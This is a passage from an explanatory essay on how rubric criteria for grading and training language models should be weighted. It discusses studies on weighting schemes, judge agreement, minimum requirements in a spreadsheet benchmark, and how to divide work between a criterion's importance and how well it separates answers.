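Part of this gain may come from breaking ties. With equal weights, two answers that meet the same number of criteria get the same reward, whereas unequal weights usually separate them.

A language model, GPT-4.1 in the main experiments, made all the judgments of importance. The consistency check can expose contradictions but not errors, so a model that always ranked headings above the dose would pass it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may lack the knowledge to judge importance in fields such as health care, and they suggest adding comparisons by experts. The number of comparisons would make this difficult, since a rubric with 20 criteria needs 380 verdicts for each prompt, or 190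 if experts see each pair only once.

### Asking users

*VibeCheck*, which Lisa Dunlap and colleagues published in 2024, relies on users' choices to determine which differences between language models matter. It looks for traits in the models' answers, such as a friendly tone. A trait must be defined well enough that different judges agree on which answer has more of it, it must distinguish one model's answers from another's, and it must help predict which answer users prefer.

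A criterion about headings could easily meet the first two conditions; only the third connects a trait to something people care about. When the researchers compared Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the traits they found were 80% accurate at identifying which model had written an answer, but only 61% accurate at predicting users' preferences.

Users' votes are an imperfect guide to importance. Someone asking about a medicine may vote for a friendly answer without noticing that the dose is wrong. Because a trait must also distinguish the models, this method cannot find an essential criterion that all of them meet. This makes it unsuitable for developers who want to set requirements, though it can help them describe how models differ.

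Asking users directly what matters avoids some of these problems. Juniper and colleagues did this when they chose asthma questions based on how many patients considered each problem important.

### How much the weights matter

Several studies have found that changing the weights makes little difference once the criteria are good. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and varied only the method of combining them. They tested a plain weighted sum and a sum in stages through a tree of categories, each with and without the correction for correlated criteria. Accuracy at picking the better answer ranged from 72.2% to 73.2% with one judge and from 71.3% to 73.3% with another.

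The plain sum already used importance ratings from 1 to 5 that a language model had assigned, so the experiment tested only refinements of importance weighting. It doesn't show that equal weights would do as well.

In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents to use tools safely. Their reward combined scores for tool choice, tool inputs, the safety of the final response, and helpfulness. Fixed weights worked about as well as weights that a language model set for each task. Safety was 0.1 to 3.0 percentage points higher with fixed weights, and general tool-use skill differed by at most one point. But removing the score for the final response lowered safety by 12 points. Removing a score is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so weights do matter when they are badly wrong.

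In the third study, *AI-Based Thesis Assessment*, Gursahaney, Idrisov and colleagues (2026) asked 84 thesis supervisors to divide 100% among the criteria for each chapter. Their weights differed from an AI grading system's defaults by as much as 16 percentage points for a single criterion. Yet when the system used the supervisors' weights to grade 80 German-language theses, the average gap between its scores and those of human graders hardly changed. The gap was 11.18% with the default weights and 10.85% with the best set of supervisors' weights, a difference well within the range of chance. Pairs of human graders differed by only 4.44%.

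The likely reason is that weights add up to 1, so increasing one means reducing others. This changes a total only if the work scores differently on those criteria. If a thesis scores 70 on one criterion and 80 on another, moving 16% of the total weight from the first to the second raises its total by only 1.6 points.

Weights have the greatest effect on uneven work, such as an answer that meets every minor criterion but recommends a fatal dose. If such answers are rare in a test set, changing the weights will barely change average accuracy. So these studies are good evidence that fine-tuning weights is seldom worth much effort, but they don't show that a rubric can safely give a correct dose the same weight as a heading.

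There is some evidence that judges are also less reliable on minor criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, had two language models judge reports by three AI research systems on 931 criteria. AI researchers had written the criteria and rated each one as nice to have, supporting or core. The table uses Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if judges agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree:

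| Criteria | Verdicts that agreed | Kappa, all three systems | Kappa, top-ranked system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice to have | 74.2% | 0.477 | 0.417 |
| Supporting | 80.9% | 0.566 | 0.389 |
| Core | 80.8% | 0.532 | 0.314 |

Overall, the judges agreed least on the nice-to-have criteria. Giving those criteria less weight therefore also reduces the influence of unreliable verdicts.

The order reverses for the top-ranked system, for which kappa was lowest on the core criteria. The judges gave the same verdict on 77.2% of these, slightly more often than on the other criteria. Kappa can be low despite frequent agreement if nearly every verdict is a pass, since two judges who pass almost everything will often agree by chance. A developer who dropped criteria with a low kappa could lose important ones because a good system usually meets them.

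### Minimum requirements

If a developer makes an essential criterion a minimum requirement, they don't have to decide how much weight to give it. They reject any answer that fails it, and keep the requirement even when every current answer passes.

*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that works partly in this way. AI agents build financial models in spreadsheets, and the benchmark checks each spreadsheet against up to 126 of 129 criteria, grouped into four levels of importance. To pass, a spreadsheet must get every final calculation right and violate at most one criterion in the top level, two in the second, three in the third and two in the lowest.

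The benchmark also reports a weighted score, which can be much higher than the pass rate. Claude Code with Fable 5.1 averaged 90.1% at its highest reasoning setting, but no agent in the study passed more than 16% of the tasks. Many criteria concern layout and format, so an agent that returned the starting file unchanged would generally earn about 50%.

On one difficult task, only one agent answered all 130 questions correctly. It still failed because of two top-level violations. It had hard-coded the dates in the model, and the spreadsheet broke when the main inputs changed substantially. A firm that planned to reuse the spreadsheet would not have been happy with it, but a client who needed the numbers only once might have been.

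Poeltl and colleagues tolerate a few violations mainly because the judge makes mistakes. In a comparison with human experts, it wrongly reported a violation in 1.82% of cases where the criterion was met. The judge decides 109 of the criteria. If its errors are independent, a perfect spreadsheet would pass all 109 only about 13% of the time. With the tolerance, it passes 94.6% of the time. The judge also missed 11.1% of real violations, so some spreadsheets pass when they should not.

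This arithmetic is a reason to keep the list of minimum requirements short and to check them reliably. The benchmark checks the calculations by comparing the agent's answers with known ones, so its strictest requirement doesn't depend on a language model's judgment.

Minimum requirements can also form part of a training reward. Loye and colleagues mark some criteria as non-negotiable and assign a penalty score to the relevant part of the reward when an attempt violates one. This is weaker than rejecting the whole attempt, because an agent that chooses an unsafe tool can still earn credit for being helpful.

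### Dividing the work between importance and discrimination

A developer should use importance to choose the rubric's criteria, set their weights and decide which are minimum requirements. The developer can then use discrimination, meaning how well each criterion separates candidates, to help decide where extra measurement is worthwhile.

Qian and colleagues tested the order of these steps on 750 pairs of answers. They chose among possible revisions to each criterion in two ways. In the first, they used only how well a revision separated sample answers and how closely two judges agreed on it. In the second, they removed revisions that failed a check of their meaning, such as whether they were relevant to the task, and then chose among the rest using the same two measures.

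| Method | Separation of answers | Revisions that failed the check | Better answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original criteria | 0.511 | – | 48.1% |
| Separation and agreement only | 0.545 | 17.8% | 49.0% |
| Check of meaning first | 0.530 | 0% | 49.9% |

Choosing by separation and agreement alone gave the greatest separation, but 17.8% of the selected revisions failed the check. Qian and colleagues got slightly better accuracy from criteria that separated the answers slightly less, but the difference in accuracy is about seven pairs in 750 and could easily be chance. The 0% in the last row was guaranteed because the method had already removed every revision that failed. The 17.8% is more informative because it shows how often a criterion that looks useful statistically is bad.

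In the 20-answer example, suppose the doctors make the right dose a minimum requirement, give credit for advice on follow-up and decide that headings don't matter. The results differ sharply from those of the weights that spread the scores most:

| Answers | Right dose | Follow-up | Headings | Weights for greatest spread | Weights by importance, with a minimum requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
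| 1 | no | yes | yes | first | rejected |
| 9 | yes | yes | yes | second | tied for first |
| 6 | yes | yes | no | third | tied for first |
| 4 | yes | no | no | last | acceptable, but lower |

The developer can now decide which criteria need more checking. The follow-up criterion divides the acceptable answers 15 to 4, so repeating doubtful verdicts on it could change the ranking. RAR² uses repeated verdicts to find stable differences. If all the answers met a minor criterion, such as naming the medicine's manufacturer, the developer could check only a sample of later answers for it.

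The dose needs careful checking even though it hardly varies, because a mistake about it is serious. If the judge gets 10% of its verdicts wrong, judging each answer once would reject about two of the 19 good answers and give the bad one a 10% chance of passing. A majority of three verdicts would reduce the error rate to 2.8% if the errors were independent. If the judge is checking against the wrong dose, repeating the question won't help, and the developer needs a pharmacist or a reference book.

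If the developer needs a single winner from the 15 tied answers, they can reasonably look for a finer distinction within a criterion that already matters. For example, one answer may tell the patient to "see a doctor if necessary" while another lists the symptoms that require a visit. *RuACT* similarly narrowed its criteria by breaking down stated requirements. If no such distinction exists, choosing at random is better than favoring answers with headings, because nobody will mistake a random choice for a judgment of quality.

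The most visible drawback of this approach is that it leaves more ties. Of the 190 pairs that the 20 answers form, the weights for greatest spread separate 133, while the doctors' scheme separates 79. In GRPO, the developer may have to generate more groups to make up for groups in which every answer ties.

Strict requirements can also stop a model from learning. If only 1% of its rollouts meet an essential criterion and every failure earns zero, there is a 92% chance that all eight rollouts in a group fail and get the same reward. The developer can give failing rollouts partial credit for meeting other criteria, as long as none of them scores higher than a rollout that passes.

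Judging importance also takes experts' time. Poeltl and colleagues put about 2,095 hours of work into their 101 tasks and the system for grading them. They saved some effort by using one list of criteria for every task, so they set each criterion's importance only once. For a new task, they decide only which of the 36 optional criteria apply. This works for financial models, which follow common conventions, but would be harder for a chatbot that answers questions on any topic.

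Finally, experts will disagree about what matters, and a majority can overlook a problem that is serious for a few people. Patients might have voted down the question about drainage tubes in the cancer questionnaire, since most of them had no tubes. A panel should therefore ask how serious a failure is for the people it affects, and separately record how many people it affects.

A developer can check whether a dispute affects the result by ranking the candidates under each side's weights. If some of the doctors insisted on a small credit for headings, the 15 tied answers would split into groups of 9 and 6, but the answer with the wrong dose would still be rejected. A dispute over whether the dose is a minimum requirement would deserve much more of the panel's time.
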